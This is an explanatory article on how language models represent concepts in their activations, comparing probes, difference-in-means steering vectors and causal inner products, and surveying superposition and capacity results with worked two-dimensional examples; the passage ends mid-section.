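# Separable or entangled: how language models represent concepts, and what steering methods assume

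## Activations, concepts and four kinds of entanglement

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. As it runs, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed list of numbers to these activations to change what the model writes, for instance to make a review more positive or an answer more truthful. This doesn't change the model's trained parameters. Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering usually takes less data than fine-tuning, the further training that developers more often use to adapt a model.

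Steering assumes that a property such as sentiment corresponds to a direction in the space of a model's activations, and that pushing the activations along that direction leaves other properties unchanged. The first assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Researchers disagree about the second assumption. Some describe the concepts inside a model as separable and others as entangled, and they do not always mean the same thing by "entangled".

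### Reading from an activation and writing to it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces one vector of several thousand numbers for each token, called the activation and written h. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a text of 100 tokens gives 3,200 activations. Each layer works from the activations of the layer before, so changing h at one point affects everything the model later computes from it.

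A concept is a property of text that can vary, such as tense, sentiment or politeness. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define it as "any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation". The words "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" differ in two such factors, sex and language, and there is a word for each combination. Park and colleagues call concepts that can vary freely in this way causally separable. Changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot undergo both.

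To find out whether activations carry a concept, researchers train a linear probe. They gather labeled texts, record h for each text at the same layer and position, and fit a vector w so that the dot product w·h (multiply matching entries, then add up) is high for texts with the concept and low for texts without it. They then test w on texts not used in the fitting. A probe is an estimate of the concept's readout, the vector whose dot product with h gives the concept's value. Its accuracy depends a good deal on which concept it is trained to detect. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, where probes for black versus white stones reached 62–75% accuracy, compared with 99% for probes for "my" versus "your" stones.

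Steering needs a vector to add, and the usual recipe is a subtraction of averages:

v = (mean of h over texts with the concept) − (mean of h over texts without it)

This is the difference-in-means vector. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces h with h + αv at a chosen layer, where α sets the strength. Too large an α degrades the writing. The vector isolates the concept only if the two sets of texts differ in nothing else. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that they often also differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary or answer format.

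The recipe is meant to find the concept direction, which is the vector by which h changes when one concept changes and the others stay the same. A concept direction and a readout are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length as h.

### Two concepts in two dimensions

Suppose that an activation had only two entries and that a model stored two concepts in it, say sentiment with value c₁ and politeness with value c₂:

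h = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂, with a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

Both concept directions have length 1. Their dot product is 0.6, so they are not orthogonal; the angle between them is about 53 degrees. A text with c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1 has the activation (2.6, 0.8).

The first entry of h overstates sentiment, giving 2.6 instead of 2, because politeness adds 0.6 to it. An exact readout for sentiment has to give 1 on a₁ and 0 on a₂. The only vector that does both is w₁ = (1, −0.75), and the same reasoning gives w₂ = (0, 1.25) for politeness. Applied to h, w₁ gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and w₂ gives 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, which are the true values.

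Now steer. The table starts from (2.6, 0.8), adds a vector, and uses the two readouts to see what has happened to each concept.

| Vector added | New activation | Change in c₁ (sentiment) | Change in c₂ (politeness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = (1, 0) | (3.6, 0.8) | +1 | 0 |
| w₁ = (1, −0.75) | (3.6, 0.05) | +1.56 | −0.94 |
| 0.64w₁ = (0.64, −0.48) | (3.24, 0.32) | +1 | −0.6 |

A vector that measures a concept perfectly can be a poor choice for steering it. Adding the concept direction a₁ raises sentiment by exactly 1 and leaves politeness unchanged, although the two concept directions overlap. Adding the readout w₁ makes the text much ruder. Even when w₁ is scaled down to raise sentiment by the same 1, politeness falls by 0.6.

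In the example, steering along a₁ causes no interference even though a₁ and a₂ are not orthogonal, contrary to a common picture of what steering requires. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes the ideal case as one in which orthogonal concept directions prevent interference. Orthogonality does prevent it, and also makes each concept's readout and direction point the same way, so confusing them does no harm. The example depends on the plane containing only two concept directions. A third would be a combination of a₁ and a₂, and no set of exact readouts could then exist for all three.

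Park and colleagues prove a version of the same relation for the last layer of a language model, where each concept has one vector for the input text and another for the output words. The vector that changes a concept has a dot product of zero with the readout of every concept causally separable from it. In the example, this means that a₁·w₂ = 0.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give a reason to think of a₁ and w₁ as different kinds of object. If someone rebuilt the model to double the first entry of every activation, and adjusted the later layers to match, the model would behave exactly as before. But a₁ would become (2, 0), while the first entry of w₁ would halve, making it (0.5, −0.75). Adding a probe's weights to an activation therefore assumes a choice of geometry that researchers seldom state.

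### Does the difference matter in real models?

Training a probe tends to produce a readout. Suppose a probe learns to detect sentiment from texts in which politeness varies freely. The average activations of positive and negative texts differ along a₁, but a score taken along a₁ also changes with politeness. The probe makes fewer mistakes if it cancels that variation, so training tilts it towards w₁. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, described this situation for a truth direction and a second, non-orthogonal one. They then fitted vectors on true and false statements about cities and added them to the activations of statements about Spanish vocabulary. They measured how far this moved the model towards treating false statements as true, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as confidently as for real truths. In Llama 2 13B, the weights of a logistic-regression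 probe scored 0.13 and the difference-in-means vector 0.77, even though the two kinds of probe classified such statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the scores were nearly equal (0.55 and 0.58), and the probe weights were better at making the model treat true statements as false.

A readout's weights can be converted back into a direction by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the data. Neuroimaging researchers had earlier faced the same problem in interpreting classifiers trained on brain scans, and *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* describes this conversion, which is due to Stefan Haufe and colleagues. If c₁ and c₂ vary independently with variance 1, the covariance matrix of h has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and multiplying it by w₁ gives (1, 0), which is a₁. The conversion also works in language models. *Chain-of-Thought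 Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the vectors for 150 probes in two models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for orthogonal ones. The median similarity between the converted weights and the difference in means was 0.99. Between the raw and converted weights, it was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

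*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) is the most careful comparison of probing and steering vectors so far. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of vectors ranging from a probe-like one, corrected for the spread of activations within each class, to the plain difference in means. They tested each vector as both a probe and a steering vector in three models, setting the steering strengths so that each vector disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. At the layer they chose in advance, the best probe was never the best steering vector. In a sweep over layers, the best steering vector was at or nearer the difference-in-means end in 59 of 60 cases.

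The loss in steering strength varies with the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21–64% as strongly as the difference in means. For sentiment, it steered about as well, and a vector between the two did 27–56% better than the difference in means, the standard choice in both recipes. That gain shrank or vanished once the probing and steering texts matched. So the gap between reading and writing is real in these models, but its size has to be measured.

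### Four things that "entangled" can mean

**Co-occurrence** means that two concepts tend to appear together in text. Park and colleagues imagine a collection in which French texts are mostly about men. A probe for French trained on it could also pick up maleness. We can't infer from this how the model stores the two concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) raised the correlation between positive sentiment and scientific subject matter in a collection of sentences by repeating those that had both. They kept the language model frozen, so the activation for any given sentence did not change.

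**Overlap** means that two concept directions are not orthogonal, or that several are linearly dependent, so that one is a combination of others. It depends only on the geometry of the directions, so a₁ and a₂ overlap whether or not cheerful texts are usually polite. The first row of the table shows that overlap alone need not spoil steering. Overlap is unavoidable when a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that small networks trained on artificial data can store extra concepts in this way when each concept is rarely present, though with some interference.

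**Mixing** occurs when one feature responds to several concepts. A feature here is one unit, or coordinate, of a learned decomposition of the activation. For example, a sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Many authors use "feature" for the concept itself, which hides the question of whether the units match the concepts. Single neurons often mix concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on unrelated clusters such as "poetry" and "dice".

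The same essay shows that mixing does not require superposition. A small network can multiply two numbers x and y by computing (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. One of its neurons will then fire when either number is large, even though the network has enough neurons to represent each number separately.

When concepts are mixed, activations alone may not be enough to identify their directions. In the two-concept example, someone who saw the activations but not c₁ and c₂ could describe every activation exactly with the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first coordinate would then be c₁ + 0.6c₂, a mixed feature, and no activation would contradict this description. Concept directions are identifiable if the available evidence determines them up to harmless ambiguities such as their order and scale. Here, that requires labels or a further assumption, for instance about how the concepts vary. Mueller and colleagues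 note that in the extreme case where two concepts always appear together, no method can tell them apart without assumptions, but in principle a couple of examples in which one appears without the other can be enough.

**Side effects** occur when an intervention that steers one concept or behaviour also changes another. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering models towards one emotion as they judged stories also shifted their judgements of other emotions. The size of each shift correlated with the distance between the steered emotion and the other emotion in a map of the model's judgements (r = 0.65). The correlation was weaker for story themes (r = 0.42).

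A side effect can come from overlap, if the steering vector is a readout such as w₁, or from co-occurrence, if the averages used to compute the vector also differed in a second concept. It can also arise when the directions are orthogonal and the steering vector is perfect. For example, if later layers make the wording more polite whenever sentiment is high, raising sentiment will change the politeness of the output, even though c₂ did not change at the layer where the researcher intervened. Using unmixed features does not guarantee that steering will change only one concept. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, most features responded to a single concept, but steering them still often changed several.

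### Three views

Park and colleagues formalized the view that concepts that can vary freely have their own directions, and that adding the right vector changes one concept and leaves the others alone. A second view, which grew out of work by Elhage and colleagues, is that a model holds more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap and some interference is unavoidable. A third view is that whether we can separate two concepts depends on how they vary in the data and on what we are willing to assume about how activations encode them.

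## The view that concepts are separable directions

The idea that concepts are directions is older than today's language models. In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found that related pairs of words had similar differences between their vectors in a small neural language model. For example, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If the difference is the same for every such pair, it works as a direction for sex, and subtracting it from the vector for a male word gives the vector for its female counterpart. The pattern was less consistent than this example suggests. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one test of such analogies and below 30% on BATS, a larger one.

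The linear representation hypothesis has versions of very different strength. The strong version holds that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. Counterexamples have refuted it, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version holds only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues complain that it is almost impossible to refute, because success with one concept in one model implies nothing about other concepts or models. Park and colleagues' version is more useful than either because it specifies the conditions a concept must meet to count as linear and separable.

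### Three claims about one concept

Park and colleagues noticed that researchers who called a concept linear could mean any of three things:

- Pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", all differ along the same line.
- A linear probe can measure the concept.
- Adding a vector changes the concept and leaves the others as they were.

They proved that these claims are closely connected at the output of a language model. Let h be the activation at the last layer and the last token. For each token y in its vocabulary, the model also holds an unembedding vector γ(y), which it uses to score y as the next word. The probability of y is

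P(y) ∝ exp(h · γ(y))

Comparing two words gives

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = h · (γ("queen") − γ("king"))

The dot product of the final hidden state h with the difference between two words' unembedding vectors is the log odds of one word over the other. If the differences for all male and female pairs lie along one line w, then w measures sex for every pair. Unlike a trained probe, w does not pick up concepts that merely co-occur with sex, because the words in each pair differ only in sex.

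Adding αa to h raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by α(a · γ("queen") − a · γ("king")), which is a positive multiple of α(a · w). Similarly, the log odds of "roi" over "king" change by a positive multiple of α times the dot product of a and the readout for French. To steer sex alone, a must have a positive dot product with w and a dot product of zero with the readout of every concept causally separable from sex. The word pairs supply w, so the remaining problem is how to get from w to a.

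### Which readouts count as orthogonal

Using w itself as the steering vector would work if the readouts of separable concepts were orthogonal. But the formula for P(y) does not determine which vectors are orthogonal. For any invertible matrix B and any fixed vector β, replacing every γ(y) with Bγ(y) + β and h with (Bᵀ)⁻¹h adds the same amount to every word's score, and this amount cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. The two versions of the model therefore write identical text and have the same training loss, but the angles between their readouts can be quite different.

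Park and colleagues therefore choose the geometry so that concepts that can vary freely of each other are orthogonal. An inner product ⟨w, w′⟩ = wᵀMw′, where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix, is causal if it gives 0 for the readouts of every causally separable pair of concepts.

Given M, the steering vector is a = Mw. It meets the two conditions for steering because its dot product with the readout w′ of a separable concept is wᵀMw′, which is 0 by the definition of M, and its dot product with w is positive. If the readouts of the separable concepts, together with w, span the space, no other direction meets both conditions.

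Finding M by measuring thousands of concepts would be hopeless, so Park and colleagues add an assumption. Draw a word at random from the vocabulary. Its value for one concept should carry no information about its value for a causally separable one: learning that a random dictionary entry is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They show that a suitable choice is then

M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

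where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. The choice is not quite unique. Orthogonality leaves one scale factor free for each dimension, and they set all of these to 1 for want of a principle for choosing them. The same recipe is often described as whitening: subtract the mean from every unembedding vector and multiply by Cov(γ)^(−1/2). The vocabulary then spreads equally in all directions, ordinary dot products equal causal inner products, and a concept's readout and its steering vector point the same way.

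The example with sentiment and politeness illustrates the formula. The readouts were w₁ = (1, −0.75) and w₂ = (0, 1.25), and their ordinary dot product is −0.94. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, one for each combination of sentiment and politeness.

| Word | Unembedding vector |
|---|---|
| negative, rude | (0, 0) |
| positive, rude | (1, −0.75) |
| negative, polite | (0, 1.25) |
| positive, polite | (1, 0.5) |

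The inverse covariance matrix M has rows (5.44, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.56). Then Mw₂ = (2.4, 3.2), and its dot product with w₁ is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, as required. For sentiment, Mw₁ = (4, 0), which is four times the concept direction a₁ = (1, 0), so the vocabulary alone was enough to find the vector that steers sentiment without changing politeness.

The assumption about random words matters because the formula depends on how often concepts co-occur in the vocabulary, though not on how often they co-occur in running text. If the vocabulary gains a second word for "positive, polite" and a second for "negative, rude", the two concepts can still vary freely, but they are now correlated across it. Mw₁ becomes 4.5a₁ − 1.5a₂, so steering with it lowers politeness by a third as much as it raises sentiment.

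### Tests in Llama 2

Park and colleagues tried this on 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B. Most, such as verb forms and pairs of countries and capitals, came from BATS, and four were pairs of languages. For each concept, they averaged the differences between the two words in each pair, then checked whether the difference for a pair left out of the average lined up with it. For 26 of the concepts, the pairs lined up much better than random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part.

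Under the estimated inner product, most concepts were nearly orthogonal, and most of the exceptions made sense. The verb concepts overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs. Capitalization overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, whereas German capitalizes all nouns. The readout for French versus Spanish, built from single words, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the readout for sex did not.

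The steering experiment added the male-to-female vector to contexts such as "Long live the". At a strength of 0.2, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and by 0.4 "king" had dropped out of the top five. The log odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed.

This steering test is easier to pass than it looks. After the last layer, only dot products with the unembedding vectors remain, so one can calculate the change in log odds by hand, and it is the same for every context. The result confirms that the unembedding vectors have the right geometry, but it doesn't show what happens when a researcher steers at layer 15 and another 17 layers process the changed activations.

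### From pairs of words to categories

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, no set of word pairs differs only in whether the word is about an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to such concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. If a vector perfectly represents "animal", all animal words must have the same dot product with it in the whitened space, and all other words must have a dot product of 0. Otherwise, steering towards animals would also make "dog" more likely relative to "cat". The dot product shared by a category's words gives its vector a natural length, so vectors for different categories can be meaningfully added and subtracted.

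Hierarchies then have a simple geometry. Making a text more about animals should not favour mammals over birds, so ℓ(animal) has to be orthogonal to ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal). It must also be orthogonal to ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal), so the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a perpendicular part for what distinguishes mammals from other animals. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms a polytope with one corner for each.

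They tested this in Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They fitted each category's vector on 70% of its words. The held-out words mostly scored close to the fitted ones, and random words scored near 0.

Steering was selective on average, but not for individual word pairs. Moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by an average of 5.1, and lowered the log odds of reptile words over mammal words by only 0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so the odds for a typical reptile–mammal pair shifted by a factor of about three, in one direction or the other.

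*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds on the same selectivity condition but treats a concept as a region. "Bird" is the part of the space where the scores for attributes such as "has feathers" and "lays eggs" all exceed their thresholds. Adding an attribute such as "can hunt" gives a smaller region, which represents a narrower concept. This account also relies on separable attribute directions, so any doubts about them apply to it too.

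### Why training might produce directions

The account so far assumes that concepts are linear. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) ask why they would be. In their model of text, a context settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next word expresses a yes or no for every concept. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but leaves sex open.

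If concepts are independent, then in contexts that leave sex open, the odds of female to male are the same whatever else the next word expresses. A well-trained model has to match those odds, so for each such context vector h, its log odds for the word pairs, h · (γ("queen") − γ("king")), h · (γ("woman") − γ("man")), and so on, must all be equal. The differences between the paired word vectors are therefore parallel within the space that these contexts span, and can vary only in directions perpendicular to it.

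Other contexts do determine sex, and the wrong word should then have a probability of zero. Because no finite vector achieves that, training keeps lengthening the differences between unembedding vectors. In this situation, gradient descent, the standard training method, is known to turn each difference towards the direction that separates the two classes of context by the widest margin. These classes are the same for every pair of words, so all the differences turn towards the same direction.

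The proof covers a simplified problem in which the activations stay fixed and only the unembedding vectors are trained. It also assumes that each combination of concepts has its own word. In simulations, Jiang and colleagues trained the activations and unembedding vectors together, and linear directions appeared even when the dependencies between concepts were random. They also argue that gradient descent tends to make independent concepts nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. That would explain why plain cosine similarity often works in practice, although the softmax formula gives no reason to expect it to.

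### Does whitening make everything orthogonal?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) raises the most serious challenge to this evidence. Whitening pushes the vocabulary's vectors as far apart as it can, and most pairs of vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions is typically around 1/√d in magnitude, or about 0.02 in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B. So the fact that two concepts are nearly orthogonal after whitening may be no evidence that the model treats them as separate.

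They make the point with an invented hierarchy. Take six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions, where whitening can make their vectors exactly orthogonal. Declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", and that a is the kind of blegg known as a "lant". By the definitions of Park and colleagues, the vectors are

ℓ(blegg) = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and ℓ(lant) = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The difference ℓ(lant) − ℓ(blegg) is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with ℓ(blegg) is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The two vectors are orthogonal, as predicted, even though the hierarchy is meaningless, and the same would be true for any other grouping of the six tokens.

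In Gemma, Golechha and colleagues made up five categories of unrelated things (one contained "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus") and got orthogonal vectors and polytopes much like those for animals. They got similar results for animal categories after replacing the model's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one. They also found that words for joy scored near zero on the axis for sadness, where one might expect clearly negative scores. They conclude that a geometry in which opposites look unrelated is a poor tool for studying models and makes it impossible to steer in both directions.

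That last complaint is the weakest. In the theory, the direction from sadness to joy is ℓ(joy) − ℓ(sadness). If the two vectors are orthogonal, adding this difference raises joy and lowers sadness, and subtracting it does the reverse. The rest of the objection is valid, and Park and colleagues responded by adding controls to their paper on hierarchies.

One control replaces the true parent with a random category. The cosine between ℓ(child) − ℓ(parent) and ℓ(parent) is close to 0 with true parents but far from 0 with random ones. Lee and colleagues find this control unconvincing, and the arithmetic supports their view. Any two unrelated vectors would pass the test, because the cosine has to be −0.71 if the child and the random parent are orthogonal vectors of equal length.

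A better control shuffles the unembedding vectors among the words, so that "mammal" and "animal" become random lists, one contained in the other. The orthogonality remained after shuffling, as expected from the blegg example, because it came from one list containing the other. Park and colleagues then fitted each category on its own random 70% of words, which breaks the containment. The cosine stayed near 0 with the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

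This result shows that the model's real categories generalize to new words, while random lists do not. In the shuffled vocabulary, a word left out when fitting the parent has no special relation to the parent vector, so the child's score on it comes out too low. In the real vocabulary, a mammal left out when fitting "animal" still scores as an animal. Given this generalization, the orthogonality more or less follows from how the vectors are defined, so the result may not amount to a new law of geometry. Similarly, the near-zero entries for the 27 concepts in Llama 2 are weak evidence of separability. The word pairs that line up and the overlaps that make sense are better evidence that the directions mean something.

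### Where the theorems stop

The proofs of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues use the formula for P(y), which involves only the last layer. Lee and colleagues stress that no one has proved the results for any earlier layer. This is a problem for steering, because they also report that probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end. Whitening by the unembedding matrix does not solve this, because earlier layers do not feed into that matrix directly.

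Relying on pairs of single words is another restriction. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no pair of words differs only in truthfulness, and that even "king" and "queen" differ as playing cards as well as in gender. To cover truthfulness, they use pairs of contrasting prompts. They take the difference between the two activations in each pair, scale all the differences to the same length and add them up. But they define a concept as a unit vector in an assumed space and drop causal separability from the definition, so it no longer guarantees that changing one concept leaves the others unchanged.

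The distinction Yao and colleagues draw between directions and readouts creates problems at every layer. If a change of coordinates multiplies activations by a matrix B, a steering vector v becomes Bv, while a readout w becomes (Bᵀ)⁻¹w. They prove that no rule for turning readouts into steering vectors stays consistent under every such change unless one also supplies an inner product. The cosine between a steering vector and a readout also depends on the coordinates. In the example with sentiment and politeness, the cosine between a₁ and w₁ is 0.8, but it is 0.55 in the equivalent model with the first entry of every activation doubled.

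A cosine between a probe and a steering vector is therefore meaningful only if there is a reason to prefer one geometry, up to rotation and overall scale. Adding a probe's weights to the activation also requires a fixed scale, because the length of the weights then matters. At the last layer, the causal inner product provides a reason to prefer one geometry, because Cov(γ)⁻¹ changes with the coordinates so that ⟨w, w′⟩ stays the same. Yao and colleagues accordingly interpret the whitening dispute as a disagreement about which inner product justifies calling two concepts orthogonal. Nobody has an equally principled inner product for the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

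### Eight languages

Languages are a hard test for separability because they share words, spelling and history. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the causal inner product to four Germanic languages (English, German, Dutch and Swedish) and four Romance ones (French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese). They used translated words to estimate a direction for each of the 28 language pairs in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

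Most language pairs had a stable direction. In Qwen3-4B, translations between English and French and between German and English aligned clearly with the direction for their pair. The alignment was weaker for closely related languages, and for Dutch and Swedish it was weak but still better than chance. Directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly close to orthogonal.

Directions that share a language are bound to overlap. The English-to-French and English-to-German directions both subtract the English vector, so their cosine would be 0.5 if the three language vectors were orthogonal and equal in length. These concepts are also not causally separable. The 28 directions provide far fewer than 28 independent tests, because if each language has one vector, the directions are all differences between eight vectors, and at most seven can be linearly independent.

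Marinov and colleagues accept that whitening can produce near-orthogonality by itself, so they focus on the cases where near-orthogonality fails, which tend to involve related languages. They compared French and Spanish passages from Wikipedia. The readouts for sex and for German versus English were nearly the same for both sets of passages, as separability requires. But the readout for Italian versus Portuguese differed between them, although neither language appeared in the passages. A monitor built on that readout would respond to a change from French to Spanish.

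The languages of each family also formed a polytope, with one language at each corner and closer relatives nearer together. Only the distances are informative, because any four points that do not lie in one plane form a polytope with a point at each corner. Language identity in these models is thus separable to a good approximation between distant languages and less so between neighbours. Even where the directions were clear, adding them did not reliably control the models' output. It shifted the log odds of the next word for many of the concepts, but had only a limited effect on the language of the text the models went on to write.

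## The view that concepts overlap by necessity

A space of d dimensions can contain at most d linearly independent vectors. In Park and colleagues' theory, each separable concept has a readout orthogonal to all the others, so one layer has room for at most d such concepts. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, but the model can write about many more people, places and things than that. If it gives each of these its own direction, most of the directions must be linear combinations of others. This argument for unavoidable overlap is plausible but hard to check because, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, researchers usually don't know which concepts a trained network represents.

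### A third concept in two dimensions

Suppose that the model with sentiment and politeness also stores formality, with value c₃ and direction a₃ = (0, 1). The activation still has only two entries, so the new direction is a combination of the old ones:

a₃ = 1.25a₂ − 0.75a₁

Raising formality by 1 adds (0, 1) to the activation. Raising politeness by 1.25 and lowering sentiment by 0.75 adds (0.75, 1) − (0.75, 0), which is also (0, 1). Later layers receive the same activation either way, so they can't process the two changes differently. No linear readout can isolate formality either, because it would have to give 0 on a₁ and a₂ and 1 on a₃, and any vector that gives 0 on a₁ and a₂ also gives 0 on a₃. The old readouts now pick up formality as well, since w₁ gives −0.75 on a₃ and w₂ gives 1.25, when both should give 0.

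This failure comes from linear dependence, not from the angle between a₁ and a₂, which is the same as when steering along a₁ changed only sentiment. *Toy Models of Superposition* defines superposition by linear dependence, while some later papers require only that directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover the concepts.

Three concepts can still share two dimensions if few of them are present at once. Formality alone is the simplest of all the combinations that produce the activation (0, 1). Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, defines the simplest combination as the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Formality alone has a sum of 1, and the mixture of politeness and negative sentiment has a sum of 2, so choosing the smallest sum gives the right answer for a text that is merely formal. But a text that is both positive and formal, with c₁ = c₃ = 1, has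 the activation (1, 1) and a sum of 2. Politeness of 1.25 with sentiment of 0.25 produces the same activation with a sum of 1.5, so the method would wrongly identify the text as very polite.

### Five concepts in a small network

*Toy Models of Superposition* showed that networks learn to exploit rarity in this way. Its authors trained a network to compress a list of artificial concept values c into a shorter vector h = Wc and then to reconstruct the list as

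ĉ = ReLU(WᵀWc + b)

The columns of W are the concept directions, and the network uses the same vectors as readouts. The bias b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.

In one experiment, the network had to fit five concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, it represented the two most important ones as orthogonal directions and did not represent the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs of opposite vectors. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five as vectors pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

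In an opposite pair, two concepts share one line, so h = c₁ − c₂. The network reads c₁ as ReLU(h) and c₂ as ReLU(−h). If only the first concept is present, with a value of 1, the readings are correctly 1 and 0. If both are present with equal values, they cancel and both readings are 0. But two independent concepts that are each present 20% of the time are both present in only 4% of cases, and at 10% this falls to 1%. Shi and colleagues note that as such concepts become rarer, the share of their variance that a ReLU decoder misses falls towards zero, while every linear decoder misses at least half of the variance.

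In the more crowded pentagon, neighbouring vectors have a dot product of 0.31, and all other pairs have a dot product of −0.81. A concept with a value of 1 therefore adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and subtracts 0.81 from the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' positive readings but also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69.

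Interference is milder in larger spaces, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension. "Toy Models of Superposition" therefore suggests that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones. It also warns that it is very unclear which of its toy-model results would generalize to real networks.

### How many concepts fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions a layer needs in order to store m concepts, of which at most k are active in any text, and read each of them with an error below ε. The answer depends on the method of reading. With compressed sensing, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough, a result that dates from 2006. If every concept must have a linear readout, they proved that

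- a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and
- at least a number proportional to (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

In the proof of the upper bound, each concept's direction is random, with each of its d entries set to +1/√d or −1/√d. Two such vectors are usually nearly orthogonal. If every dot product between different concepts is below ε/k, then k active concepts together change the reading of any concept by less than ε. A set of directions that meets this condition exists for any number of concepts m up to exp(dε²/4k²).

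With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.5, the guarantee depends heavily on how many concepts are active at once. This ε is small enough to tell a present concept (1) from an absent one (0).

| Concepts active at once (k) | Concepts guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 2 trillion |
| 5 | about 28,000 |
| 10 | about 12 |

So the capacity is exponential in d, but with ten active concepts this construction guarantees fewer concepts than the 4,096 that orthogonal directions provide. Better arrangements may exist, but the lower bound implies that none avoids the nearly quadratic dependence on k. Adding a threshold or a ReLU after each readout does not help. It helped in the toy network because training rewarded good average performance, whereas Garg and colleagues require every combination of k concepts to be readable. Shi and colleagues caution that seemingly conflicting bounds often make different assumptions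 about the decoder, the concept values or the permitted error. For instance, *The Ball and the Box* (2026) obtains a capacity exponential in d/k, rather than d/k², under its own criteria for success.

These results about reading also matter for steering. Adding αaᵢ to an activation changes the reading of another concept j by α(wⱼ·aᵢ). In the row for five concepts, these dot products can be as large as 0.1, so a steering strength of 5 can shift an unrelated reading by 0.5, enough to turn "absent" into "present". Overlap that is harmless at ordinary concept values may therefore become harmful at high steering strengths.

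Garg and colleagues also show that the angle between two concept directions is a poor guide to interference. They start with nearly orthogonal vectors, then add one long vector to every concept direction and a different one, nearly orthogonal to the first, to every readout. The concept directions then all point almost the same way, as do the readouts, but each readout is nearly orthogonal to its own concept's direction. Reading still works because the two added vectors contribute almost nothing to the dot products between readouts and directions. This arrangement requires long vectors. If all lengths are close to 1 and the errors are small, each readout must nearly match its concept's direction, and different concepts must be nearly orthogonal.

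### When interference helps

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) showed that overlap can improve a network's accuracy when concepts tend to occur together, so it is not only a drawback of storing more concepts.

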